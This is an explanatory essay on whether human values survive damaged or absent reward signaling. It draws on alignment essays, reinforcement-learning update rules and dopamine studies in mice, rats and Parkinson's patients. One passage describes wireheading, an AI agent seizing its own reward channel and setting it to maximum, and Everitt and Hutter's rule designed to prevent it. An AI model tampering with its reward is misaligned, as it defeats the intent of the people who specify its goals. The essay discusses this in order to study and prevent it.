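# Do human values persist when reward signaling is damaged or absent?

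## The claim that reward is the ground truth of values

A reward signal is a quantity, in a brain or a training program, that marks an outcome as better or worse and changes later behavior. In humans and other mammals, much of this signaling depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward and in the drive to act. A value is something a person cares about or judges worth pursuing, such as a friendship, a craft or good food. People acquire many of their values through experiences that felt good or bad, which raises the question of whether values are anything more than reward. One way to find out is to study diseases, injuries, drugs and animal experiments that disrupt reward signaling.

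*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) describes a straightforward view in which people make decisions using explicit representations of value in the brain, and those representations are their values. Work on reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns behavior from reward, suggests that a brain may hold two kinds: a representation of the reward of an outcome itself, and a value estimate, which is a learned, stored prediction of how much reward a situation or action will bring. In a healthy brain the two usually agree. Damage can make them differ, because a stored prediction may remain after the reward that produced it is gone.

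In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), stated the reward view unusually explicitly in their essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. People say that they thought they wanted something, but tried it and found it dull. Such a remark reports a mistaken belief about a value, so Wentworth and Lorell infer that people carry an internal map of their own values and revise it on evidence. But facts about the outside world do not settle what anyone should want, and it is not obvious where evidence about values could come from. In their view it comes from reward, which the brain treats as evidence about what the person values, much as a scientist treats a reading on an instrument.

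In their worked example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. The eater then learns that they are ant larvae. Picturing the larvae squirming causes disgust, a negative reward signal, and the eater's opinion of the dish falls. Next the eater hears that escamoles are very healthy. No reward signal follows, but the eater already values health and so infers that the dish is better than it seemed. Finally the eater reflects that people have a built-in aversion to insects in the mouth, which would have produced the disgust in any case. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about values, and the eater partly reverses the earlier downgrade. Statisticians call this last step explaining away. In the same way, someone who learns that the sprinkler was on has less reason to infer rain from a wet sidewalk. *Reward is the evidence from which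 we learn about our values*, a discussion of the essay, applies this step to a sadist who feels good when hurting people but avoids doing it. If a hardwired response accounts for the pleasure, the pleasure is poor evidence that the sadist values other people's pain.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out an idealized mathematical version. In their model a judge, the "principal," has a true utility function $u^*$ that assigns a number to every state of the world. The agent never sees $u^*$. In state $s$ the principal emits the reward $u^*(s)$, and the agent receives a reward $r$, which is the same number unless something has tampered with the channel. The agent begins with a probability $C(u)$ for each candidate utility function $u$ and updates it by Bayes' rule:

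$$C_{\text{new}}(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C(u)}{\sum_{v:\, v(s)=r} C(v)} & \text{if } u(s) = r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each reward eliminates every candidate that implied a different number for state $s$. Dividing by the sum over the remaining candidates $v$ makes their probabilities add up to 1 again. A chess program can learn which positions count as wins this way. Everitt and Hutter wanted to prevent wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward channel and sets it to the maximum. They prove that treating reward as evidence is not enough, because without a further constraint their agent values every action exactly as a plain reward-maximizer does. They therefore add a rule against any action that would make the reward the agent expects to observe differ from the reward its beliefs about $u$ imply.

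In a second essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell consider what reward signals are evidence of, given that a human brain has no equivalent of an outside chess judge. They describe a television showing a bizarre object, which they call a squirgle. One-off code generated the video, and no squirgle exists anywhere. A viewer can still recognize the squirgle from scene to scene, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that supposing a single object lets the viewer describe the images more compactly. In their account, values are real in the same sense, and reward signals play the role of the screen. A person's values are whatever consistent valuation best compresses the stream of reward signals reaching their brain. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the stream might not compress well, in which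 case a skeptic about values would be right.

Wentworth and Lorell's ground-truth claim is that a person's values are whatever the pattern of that person's reward signals encodes, so there are no separate underlying values that the signals measure. This goes further than Everitt and Hutter's mathematical model, in which $u^*$ would still exist in the principal if the reward channel stopped working.

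Compression also has to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Aging and pregnancy alter a person's rewards for years, and Wentworth and Lorell count that as a change in values. By contrast, someone who expected to enjoy power but feels squeamish about stepping on others to get it has learned about values they already had. In the comments, they discuss rats that normally find strong salt unpleasant but find it rewarding when their bodies are short of it. Two opposite values would describe the rats' changing rewards, but one constant value, keeping the body in balance, may describe them more briefly.

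Wentworth and Lorell think a person should treat a drug rush as a fault in the reward signal, just as viewers blame the television set when half the screen turns solid blue. But in the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a 2025 essay that describes values as roughly the "yumminess or yearning" felt on imagining something, Wentworth says that heroin can already overwrite a person's values. The two remarks are compatible if a brief disturbance is a fault in the signal and a lasting one changes the values themselves. Ten years of blunted reward from a chronic illness could count as either.

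### A brain that loses its reward signals

A reader of the second essay proposed a case that tests the claim. Suppose a person's brain loses all its reward signals, leaving them in a state like depression, without disgust or excitement. They also have a device that can program rewards back in. With some effort, it could restore the old thrill of solving a problem or the old revulsion at eating bugs, or it could install responses they never had. The reader asked what this person would do, and whether reward signals can be evidence of anything once the person has programmed them.

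The authors' side answered that someone who expected to enter this state should, judging by their present values, arrange some pressure on their future self to restore the old rewards. The brain already does part of this, since most everyday planning draws on stored value estimates, which would remain "at least for a time" after the rewards fell to zero. Friends would also press for the old rewards to be restored. But a mind that had never had values or rewards would have no reason to prefer one setting of the device to another.

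The reader still objected that the person in this story uses values to choose rewards, so the values must consist of more than the screen shows. The response was no, based on an analogy from software. A messaging app stores its users' messages in a database and keeps copies in a cache, which is faster but less stable. If something wipes the database, an engineer can refill it from the cache. Engineers would still call the database the source of ground truth, because "the weird case is in fact weird." By this analogy, values that survive a loss of reward are stored copies, while reward remains their normal source.

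Brief persistence therefore cannot refute the ground-truth claim. If a man without reward signals still prefers his daughter's company to a stranger's next week, the database reply predicts exactly that. Duration is more informative. The authors gave no figure for how long the copies last, but a cache that went on for decades with nothing to refresh it would start to look like a second database. (How fast stored estimates should fade depends on the learning rule.)

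Self-correction is an even better test, but it is harder to apply. A cache can return what was stored in it, but it can't detect that an entry was wrong. If a person lost reward signaling and later found that an old preference had been a mistake, they would be doing something that only the database can do in the analogy. But in the escamoles example, a fact about health and a fact about insects changed the eater's opinion without any new reward. A revision therefore counts against the claim only if the person could not have derived it from other values they already held. Testing whether people form new values avoids much of this difficulty. If someone without reward signals came to care about a new thing for its own sake, the cache would have no earlier copy to return.

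### What people say, choose and work for

Each of these tests needs a way to tell what a person values. Wentworth and Lorell warn that stated preferences, observed choices and momentary bliss are only proxies, and that each fails in some cases. In *the ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug* (2025), Wentworth adds that the noncommittal sense of the word "values" is intentional. An experimenter needs something more definite and can choose from three measures: what people say matters to them, what they choose when choosing is easy, and what they work for unprompted.

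Different measures of preference give different results when reward signaling is damaged. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of dopamine and energy use, describes experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changing animals' dopamine function did not change which food they preferred when they could eat freely. When the preferred food took effort to get, raising dopamine made the animals work harder for it and choose it more often. A researcher who measured only effort would have reported a change in preference that did not appear when the food was free.

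A patient who says that family matters most may be reporting a present concern or reciting something learned long before the illness, so verbal reports are the measure most open to the database reply. Animal studies can measure only choice and effort. In people, the most useful studies take more than one measure from the same person.

### The reward system in outline

Much of the brain's dopamine comes from two neighboring groups of neurons in the midbrain. Neurons in the substantia nigra send their fibers mainly to the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure made up of the putamen and the caudate nucleus. Dopamine there helps to start, select and scale voluntary movements, according to *Dopaminergic Radiopharmaceutical Imaging in Parkinsonian Syndromes*. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area supply the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, and the amygdala, hippocampus and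 prefrontal cortex. *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* links these pathways to wanting, the pull of a reward or its cue on attention and action.

Liking, the pleasure reaction to receiving a reward, depends on much smaller sites that respond to opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine. One site, in the nucleus accumbens, measures about a cubic millimeter. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* reports that injecting an opioid drug there tripled animals' liking reactions to sugar, while injections elsewhere in the same region made the animals eat more without making the sugar any more pleasant. A second site lies just downstream, in the ventral pallidum. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* describes neurons there that normally fire for sugar but not for very salty water, and that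 fire for both once a drug has induced a salt appetite. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* contrasts the small, fragile circuit for liking with the large, robust dopamine system for wanting.

### What each kind of damage spares

Dopamine-deficient mice come closest to losing one chemical and nothing else. They lack the gene for tyrosine hydroxylase, the enzyme that makes the precursor of dopamine, and geneticists restore the gene only in the cells that need it to make the related messenger noradrenaline. Untreated, the mice starve within about a month of birth. Daily injections of L-dopa, a drug that the brain turns into dopamine, keep them alive. Hnasko, Sotak and Palmiter (2005), in *Morphine reward in dopamine-deficient mice*, tested them 18 to 24 hours after an injection, when brain dopamine had fallen below 1 percent of the level in control mice. *Reward circuitry dysfunction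 in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* reports that 10 percent of the usual dopamine level in the striatum is enough for normal feeding and survival.

Each dose of L-dopa restores dopamine signaling in these mice for about eight hours, long enough for them to learn what food is worth. Researchers also disagree about whether the mice's brains adapt to the lack of dopamine. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, Fujita, Hagino and colleagues (2017) found that 72 hours after their last dose, the mice still came to eat soft gel food about as often as normal mice, though they ate less. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, stopped normal mice from eating during three hours of observation but did not significantly reduce eating in the deficient mice. Fujita and colleagues suspect that some other mechanism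 compensates for the missing dopamine. Hnasko and colleagues had thought this unlikely because the mice received daily doses. If Fujita's group is right, an ordinary brain that suddenly lost dopamine may be able to do less than these mice can.

Parkinson's disease is the main human case of damaged reward signaling. Neurons in the substantia nigra die progressively, and patients develop tremor, rigidity, slowness and poor balance. Doctors give L-dopa (levodopa) rather than dopamine itself because L-dopa crosses readily from the blood into the brain, where an enzyme converts it to dopamine (Riederer, Strobel et al., 2025, *Levodopa treatment*). Later in the disease, the drug's effect fluctuates. Patients alternate between "ON" phases, when it controls their symptoms, and "OFF" phases, when the symptoms return, so researchers can compare the same person with more dopamine and with less.

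The loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease is severe but uneven. Post-mortem studies cited in *Putamen dopamine synthesis, vesicular storage, and metabolism in Parkinson disease* found that the putamen had lost about 98 percent of its dopamine. Scans of living patients in *Multimodal neuroimaging elucidates the posterior-to-anterior gradient of nigrostriatal degeneration in Parkinson’s disease* showed that a marker of dopamine terminals was down by roughly 60 percent in the back of the putamen and by a little over a third in the caudate. In monkeys with a drug-induced version of the disease, *Structural Plasticity of GABAergic Pallidothalamic Terminals in MPTP-Treated Parkinsonian Monkeys* reports much milder damage in the nucleus accumbens and many surviving neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Parkinson's disease therefore affects movement most and leaves some of the brain circuitry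 involved in wanting intact.

Localized brain damage can affect pleasure more directly. According to *Can they Feel?*, the ventral pallidum is the only pleasure site whose destruction abolishes normal liking in rodents, and people with damage there have reported anhedonia, a reduced pleasure or interest in things they once enjoyed. In experiments reviewed in *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms*, partial damage to the dopamine pathway from the substantia nigra instead made rodents work less for sugar.

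Depression is the least clear-cut case. *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like behaviors* describes weakened brain responses to outcomes better than expected, while responses to worse ones often stay normal or grow stronger. *Meta-analysis of neural correlates of working memory, reward, and emotion processing* pooled imaging studies and found no consistent difference between depressed and healthy people on reward tasks. A diagnosis of depression is therefore weak evidence that a person's reward signals have failed. Deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a chosen brain area, belongs with these cases for the opposite reason, because it drives a circuit artificially.

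| Case | What it damages or drives | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine-deficient mice | Dopamine production throughout the brain, between doses of L-dopa | The dopamine neurons themselves, opioid-based pleasure, whatever the mice learned during doses |
| Lesions | A single site or pathway: liking after ventral pallidum damage, effort after partial dopamine lesions | Circuits outside the damaged area |
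| Blocking drugs | The action of dopamine at its receptors, for some hours | Dopamine neurons, opioid sites, stored value estimates |
| Parkinson's disease | Dopamine supply to the putamen above all, and less severely to the caudate | Much of the supply to the nucleus accumbens, stored value estimates |
| Depression | Responses to better-than-expected outcomes, in some patients | Often the responses to worse-than-expected outcomes |
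| Deep brain stimulation | Activity around the electrode, which the current alters | Reward circuits beyond the electrode's reach |

No case in the table removes all reward signaling, and no known patient matches the reader's thought experiment. The nearest human counterparts to the mice may be children with AADC deficiency, a rare inherited disorder that impairs the enzyme that turns L-dopa into dopamine. *Gene therapy for aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency* reports on seven such children, aged four to nine, after surgeons delivered a working copy of the gene to the midbrain. Dopamine metabolism rose in all seven, and within a year four could sit independently. But the disorder also impairs serotonin and causes severe developmental disability from infancy, so it is very hard to tell what such a child cared about before treatment.

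## What learning theory predicts when a reward signal fails

A disease or a drug can interrupt reward signaling at several points, and the effect on behavior depends on which point it reaches. Learning theory makes these effects precise enough to test. Its standard rule for revising a value estimate after an experience is

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma V' - V$$

Here $V$ is the estimated value of the present situation, $r$ is the reward received there, and $V'$ is the estimated value of the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes delayed reward count for less than immediate reward. The reward prediction error $\delta$ is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value the animal expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that error each experience adds to $V$.

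Suppose a bell always rings just before a meal. The meal has a value estimate of 10 and the bell has an estimate of 0. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The prediction error for the bell is $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$, so the bell's estimate rises to $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ before the animal has eaten anything. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that a predictable jump in the value estimate from one moment to the next means the earlier estimate was too low.

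Many dopamine neurons behave much as $\delta$ does. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, review the macaque recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague made famous in 1997. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. An animal that already knows that a light predicts food normally learns nothing about a tone added to the light, because the food produces no error. When Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the added cue. Inhibiting the neurons had the opposite effect, as if an expected reward had not come. But the equation covers only part of what dopamine does. Dudhabhate and Costa also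 describe dopamine neurons that do not follow the pattern, and learning that depends on dopamine but involves no reward.

### Four ways for the signal to fail

The simplest case is a task with one step. An animal presses a lever and food worth 10 arrives. The trial then ends, so $V'$ drops out and $\delta = r - V$. After long training, $V = 10$ and the error is zero. In this example, $\alpha$ is 0.1.

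**The reward stops, but the error signal still works.** On the next trial $\delta = 0 - 10 = -10$, and $V$ falls to 9. Each further trial reduces $V$ by a tenth, so after $n$ trials $V = 10 \times 0.9^n$. $V$ is about 3.5 after 10 trials and less than 1 after 22. An illness that removed the reward signal from food would have the same effect on $V$ as an empty food tray, since $r$ is zero in both cases.

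Psychologists call the resulting decline in behavior extinction. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* that animals relearn an extinguished behavior faster than they first learned it, and that a single unexpected reward can bring it back almost to full strength. Extinction also depends heavily on the setting in which it took place. Mollick and colleagues infer that the original learning largely survives and that extinction adds a second, opposing set of connections. The falling $V$ is best read as the net result of the original learning and this opposing set.

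**If the error signal $\delta$ is always zero**, the learned value $V$ stays at 10. It stays there even if the experimenter empties the food tray, because learning that the food is gone also requires an error. The value of a new lever that delivers food starts at zero and stays there. The animal keeps the values it learned from reward before the failure, but it can't update them or learn new ones from reward.

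**The error signal is biased downward.** Food worth 10 still arrives, but a fault subtracts 4 from every error. The animal learns from $\delta = 10 - V - 4$, which is zero only when $V = 6$, so its estimate $V$ falls toward 6 and reaches about 7.4 after 10 trials. The estimate falls only when the animal presses the lever, because otherwise it generates no errors about the task.

A blunted reward can produce the same curve. If the food still arrives but registers as 6 instead of 10, the error is again $6 - V$. Varying the size of the reward distinguishes the two faults. The learned value of a lever that delivers nothing should settle at 0 if the fault shrinks every reward by 40 percent, but at −4 if the fault subtracts a constant, in which case the animal would learn to avoid the lever.

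Unequal learning rates can also bias a learner's estimate of reward. Suppose an outcome is 10 or 0 with equal chances, and the learner uses a rate of 0.05 for good surprises and 0.15 for bad ones. The estimate $V$ settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance, at $0.05 \times (10 - V) = 0.15 \times V$. This gives 2.5, although the average outcome is 5. The learner would still estimate a perfectly predictable reward correctly. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) base a theory of depression on this asymmetry in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*. They propose that the illness silences mainly the dopamine neurons that respond most strongly to good surprises, though they call this the most speculative part of the theory.

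Dopamine neurons fire at a steady background rate and pause when an outcome is worse than expected. The rest of the brain might therefore treat a loss of dopamine as a silent error signal, or as a biased one that constantly indicates worse-than-expected outcomes. The inhibition experiments make the second reading plausible, and experiments on mice that practiced a skill under dopamine blockade provide direct evidence about it.

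**The estimate is intact, but action is weakened.** The update rule does not cover this failure, because it has no term for how fast an animal acts. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, supplied one. In their model an animal chooses an action and also the delay $\tau$ with which to carry it out. Acting quickly costs effort, which they set at $C/\tau$, where $C$ is the cost of haste. Acting slowly also has a cost, because the animal could have been earning reward in the meantime. If it earns reward at an average rate $R$, a delay of $\tau$ forgoes $R\tau$. The best delay minimizes the sum of the two costs:

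$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\left(\frac{C}{\tau} + R\tau\right) = -\frac{C}{\tau^2} + R = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{C}{R}}$$

With $C = 4$ and $R = 1$, the best delay is 2 seconds. If $R$ falls to 0.25, the best delay doubles to 4 seconds. The value of a particular reward appears in the formula only through its contribution to $R$, so a change in $R$ speeds up or slows down everything the animal does. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats hurry even when grooming. Food is worth more to them, which raises $R$, so they lose more reward with each second away from the lever.

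They propose that the slowly changing background level of dopamine carries $R$, while its brief bursts and pauses carry $\delta$. An animal that lost background dopamine would then behave as if it lived in an environment with few rewards. To simulate this loss, they changed only $R$, cutting it to 40 percent of its normal level, which by the formula makes delays about 1.6 times as long. The simulated rats pressed the lever less, especially when each pellet required many presses, as real rats with dopamine lesions do. The simulated rats also slowed down on easy schedules, but this reduced their total presses less because they spent most of the session eating.

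Background dopamine may not represent $R$. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports a test of healthy people on two tasks that required effort. Manipulating dopamine changed how vigorously they responded, but independently of what their time was worth. That counts against explaining the slowing by a change in $R$. The slowing would look the same if dopamine instead altered the cost of effort, $C$, since raising $C$ fourfold also doubles the delay.

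### Telling the failures apart

An animal that has stopped pressing a lever could have any one of three of these failures, and an animal that keeps pressing could still have lost its error signal. An experimenter can tell the failures apart by letting only some animals practice while the signal is missing, testing whether the animals learn anything new, and restoring the signal.

| Failure | Animals that practice during the loss | Animals that do not practice | Learning from reward during the loss | First trial after the signal returns |
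|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops | Decline gradually | Keep the old estimate | Intact, including learning that the reward has gone | Low if the animal practiced, then often a rapid recovery |
| Silent error signal | Keep the old estimate | Keep the old estimate | None | Same as before the loss |
| Biased error signal | Decline gradually although the reward still comes | Keep the old estimate | Present but too pessimistic | Low if the animal practiced, with relearning needed |
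| Weakened action | Slow from the first trial | Slow as soon as they are tested | Normal on each trial | Normal speed at once |

The first trial after the signal is restored is the most informative, because the animal has not yet had a chance to relearn. In the worked example, an animal whose action was only weakened would begin at 10, while one with a biased error signal would begin at 7.4 and need about 10 more normal trials to climb back to 9. Researchers call it aberrant learning when an animal learns to hold back an action because it practiced the action while its dopamine signaling was impaired.

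Niv and colleagues apply the same logic to the first trial after damage. In an experiment they discuss, a rat in a T-shaped maze can take one pellet from an open arm or climb a barrier for four. Healthy, hungry rats usually climb. After losing dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, they come to prefer the single pellet. Niv and colleagues suggest that the damage halves the learning signal, so the rat learns to value four pellets as much as it once valued two, and one pellet as much as half a pellet. The advantage of climbing shrinks from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may no longer outweigh the effort. The rat needs a few trials to learn these lower values, so on its first choice after the damage it should still climb the barrier, but more slowly. If it refused to climb on that first choice, that would be evidence against their account.

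That example also shows that one injury can cause two failures at once. A weakened animal makes fewer attempts per hour, so it may seem to learn poorly even if it learns normally from each attempt. Experimenters have to compare animals by number of trials as well as by elapsed time.

The database reply treats surviving values as stored copies, and these predictions make it harder to test that reply by how long values last. In the update rule, a stored estimate fades only through experience, and only if an error signal works, so time alone does not weaken it. A man who stops going to concerts when they stop giving him pleasure has no new errors to learn from, and he could keep his old estimate of concerts for decades. That lasting estimate would be evidence against the reply only if he had kept going to concerts and had shown in some other way that he could still learn from disappointment.

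Estimates that depend on other estimates should also last longer. Suppose a cue with a value estimate of 9 leads to food with an estimate of 10, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the reward stops. On the first trial the food's estimate falls to 9, but the cue's error is $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, so its estimate does not change. After 10 trials the food's estimate is at 35 percent of its original value and the cue's is at 74 percent. Much of what people care about, such as a career or a reputation, is many steps from immediate reward. The rule predicts that such concerns will fade slowly, so their slow fading is weak evidence that they have a source other than reward.

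### When reward is evidence

A person who treats reward as evidence about their values should respond to a failure differently. Everitt and Hutter, who call this kind of learning value reinforcement learning, assume that the reward goes wrong only when the agent deliberately tampers with its own sensors. Illness can damage the signal without any tampering, but their update rule doesn't allow for this, so someone 90 percent sure that they value music would drop to zero after a single joyless concert. A more realistic version needs to include a signal that sometimes fails by accident.

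Suppose the person is 90 percent sure of valuing music and feels nothing on hearing it. If they do value music, felt pleasure has a 10 percent chance of failing to appear. If they don't, it has a 90 percent chance of being absent. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{values music} \mid \text{no pleasure}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

A second, independent concert without pleasure would lower confidence that the person values music to 10 percent. But if the person knows that the signal is broken, they will feel no pleasure whether or not they value music. Both likelihoods are then 1, so confidence should stay at 90 percent however many concerts they attend.

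Between these two cases, the person suspects a fault but isn't sure. If they thought before the concert that the signal was equally likely to be broken or working, then after feeling nothing at it they should be about 84 percent sure that they value music and 85 percent sure that the signal is broken. The evidence for a fault is stronger when the signal fails for many things at once. A working signal would fail to respond 18 percent of the time to any one thing the person was as confident of valuing as music. If failures are independent, it would fail for five such things together only about once in 5,000 times. Someone who suddenly feels nothing for music, food, friends, work and sunsets therefore has strong reason to think the signal is broken and to keep their opinion of all five.

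With $r$ at zero and a working error signal, the update rule lowers $V$ on every trial, whether or not the patient knows what is wrong. An experimenter could test whether this knowledge matters by giving people a drug that blunts pleasure and telling only half of them about that effect. If the informed group's judgments of what matters to them hold steady while the uninformed group's decline, people are reasoning about the signal. If the informed group also starts choosing a valued activity less often, their stored estimate of its value is probably falling even though their judgment of it is not.

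People may not respond ideally to an altered reward signal. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes someone whose allergy pill makes them more and more tired. Eventually they stop blaming the pill and decide that their work and New Year's resolutions no longer matter because they want sleep. They know the pill is the cause, but they still adopt the altered signal as their own wish.

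### Planning from knowledge of outcomes

The animal described so far chooses by consulting a stored estimate. It could instead plan, by working out what an action will lead to and judging that outcome under current conditions. Computer scientists call the first method model-free, because it keeps no model of what actions lead to, and the second model-based. After hearing that the cook at a favorite restaurant has left, a diner who plans goes elsewhere that evening, while one who relies on a stored estimate keeps going back until a few bad meals lower the estimate.

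In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted salt solution into rats' mouths whenever a metal lever slid into the cage with a sound. The solution was three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall was paired with sugar, and a third lever was paired with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

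Robinson and Berridge then injected drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80 percent also showed the mouth movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste. They had not yet tasted salt in the new state, so they had no pleasant experience of it to remember. Their behavior toward the other two levers did not change. When their sodium levels recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution again.

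A stored estimate of the lever's value cannot explain this. As Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, that estimate would have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt in the new state and learned from the surprise. Instead, the rats must have remembered that this lever meant salt and evaluated salt afresh. Ordinary planning doesn't easily explain this either, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of salt. The brain had to base the new evaluation on the state of the body. Dayan and Berridge also caution that the result concerns how strongly a cue attracts an animal. When an animal has to perform an action to obtain an outcome, it may need to taste the outcome in its new state before it will work harder for it.

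Animals may not need full planning to revalue a reward when their needs change. The *Reward Bases* model stores a separate estimate for each type of reward and weights it by the body's current needs. A rat could keep the same estimate of how much salt a lever brings, but weight salt negatively on most days and positively when it is short of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* likewise lets bodily state change how strongly a learned cue attracts an animal, without new learning. Dopamine release seems to follow such changes. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a food cue released less dopamine after rats had eaten their fill, even though the cue had not been paired with food again. They conclude that stored estimates and knowledge of outcomes both govern dopamine release.

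The salt-deprived rats had working reward systems, so the experiment does not show what planning can do without one. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt cue and the salt appetite together strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain area that supplies its dopamine. Damage to these areas might impair the re-evaluation as well as the learning. But the experiment does show that an animal can want something that has never rewarded it. A defender of the ground-truth claim can again answer that the rats valued bodily balance all along, and could say something similar about a patient without reward signals who takes up swimming because a doctor recommends it for a bad back.

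## Pleasure, anhedonia and what depressed people still value

Someone who has stopped going to concerts may no longer enjoy music, may enjoy it but lack the motivation to go, or may expect the evening to go badly. The difference matters for the ground-truth claim because pleasure is itself a reward signal. If losing dopamine abolished pleasure, an animal with almost no dopamine would come close to the imagined person whose brain has lost every reward signal. Experiments on taste are the most direct way to test whether pleasure depends on dopamine.

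### Taste reactions without dopamine

Most tests of reward measure how much an animal eats, what it chooses or how hard it works, all of which depend on wanting. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, needed a measure of liking that would work in an animal that refuses to eat, so they used facial reactions. Human babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they can control their expressions for other people, and apes and monkeys make similar faces. Sugar makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and lick its paws, while bitter quinine makes it gape, rub its chin and flail its forelimbs. The experimenters ran each liquid into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat did not have to seek or choose anything. They filmed its face from below and counted the movements in slow motion.

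Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, at a point where the fibers from both midbrain dopamine groups run close together. Most of the rats then ate nothing, even with moist cereal in the cage, so the researchers fed them by stomach tube. They analyzed only the 12 rats that never resumed eating, because they wanted to know whether rats could still like food after they had stopped wanting it. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum, and three of those had lost more than 99 percent both there and in the nucleus accumbens. The earlier paper *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) had also found normal taste reactions, but its rats had lost only about 85 percent of their dopamine on average, which might have left enough for pleasure.

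The depleted rats made about as many liking reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and made more of them when the sugar was stronger. They gaped at quinine as usual. The eight rats with the greatest dopamine losses in the dorsal striatum made somewhat more liking reactions than the healthy ones, but the three of them that had also lost nearly all the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens did not.

The depleted rats' forebrains still controlled their facial reactions to taste. This needed testing because a rat makes the same faces after surgeons have cut the connection between its brainstem and its forebrain, so a depleted rat could stick out its tongue at sugar while the rest of its brain registers no pleasure. Berridge and Robinson gave the depleted rats a new sweet drink and then an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A rat with a disconnected forebrain cannot learn from such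 pairings to gape at the taste, but after three pairings the depleted rats gaped at the drink as much as healthy rats did. Diazepam, a sedative that makes rats react to food as if it tasted better, also worked normally. In the three most depleted rats it roughly tripled the liking reactions, from 4.7 to 14.3 on average, though three rats are too few for the change to be statistically significant. These results don't settle whether a rat consciously enjoys sugar, but a brain can use liking as a reward signal either way.

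Drugs that block dopamine receptors also make rats eat less and work less for food without shifting their taste reactions toward disgust. One laboratory had reported that the blocker pimozide gradually reduced liking when a taste lasted several minutes, but when it re-examined this with other researchers, they did not reproduce the crucial result.

In *Reward without dopamine*, Cannon and Palmiter (2003) gave dopamine-deficient mice a choice between water and sugar solution and recorded every lick. The mice preferred the sugar. They also preferred saccharin to water, and saccharin has no calories, so calories alone don't explain the preference. Once they started on a sweet drink, they licked faster and for longer than normal mice, but they started less often and took fewer licks in total.

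On the database reply, the mice might prefer sugar because they learned its value while on L-dopa and stored a copy. That is unlikely, because Cannon and Palmiter's youngest mice strongly preferred sugar before they had ever eaten with dopamine in their brains. Their preference could still depend on reward, however, since a mouse that likes sweetness has a reward signal for it.

Extra dopamine increases wanting but not liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears released dopamine, which leaves about 70 percent more dopamine between their neurons. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and needed fewer trials to learn the task. When sugar touched their tongues,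 they made no more liking reactions than ordinary mice. Berridge and Robinson report that electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which also activates dopamine neurons, makes rats eat avidly but, if anything, react to the food with more disgust.

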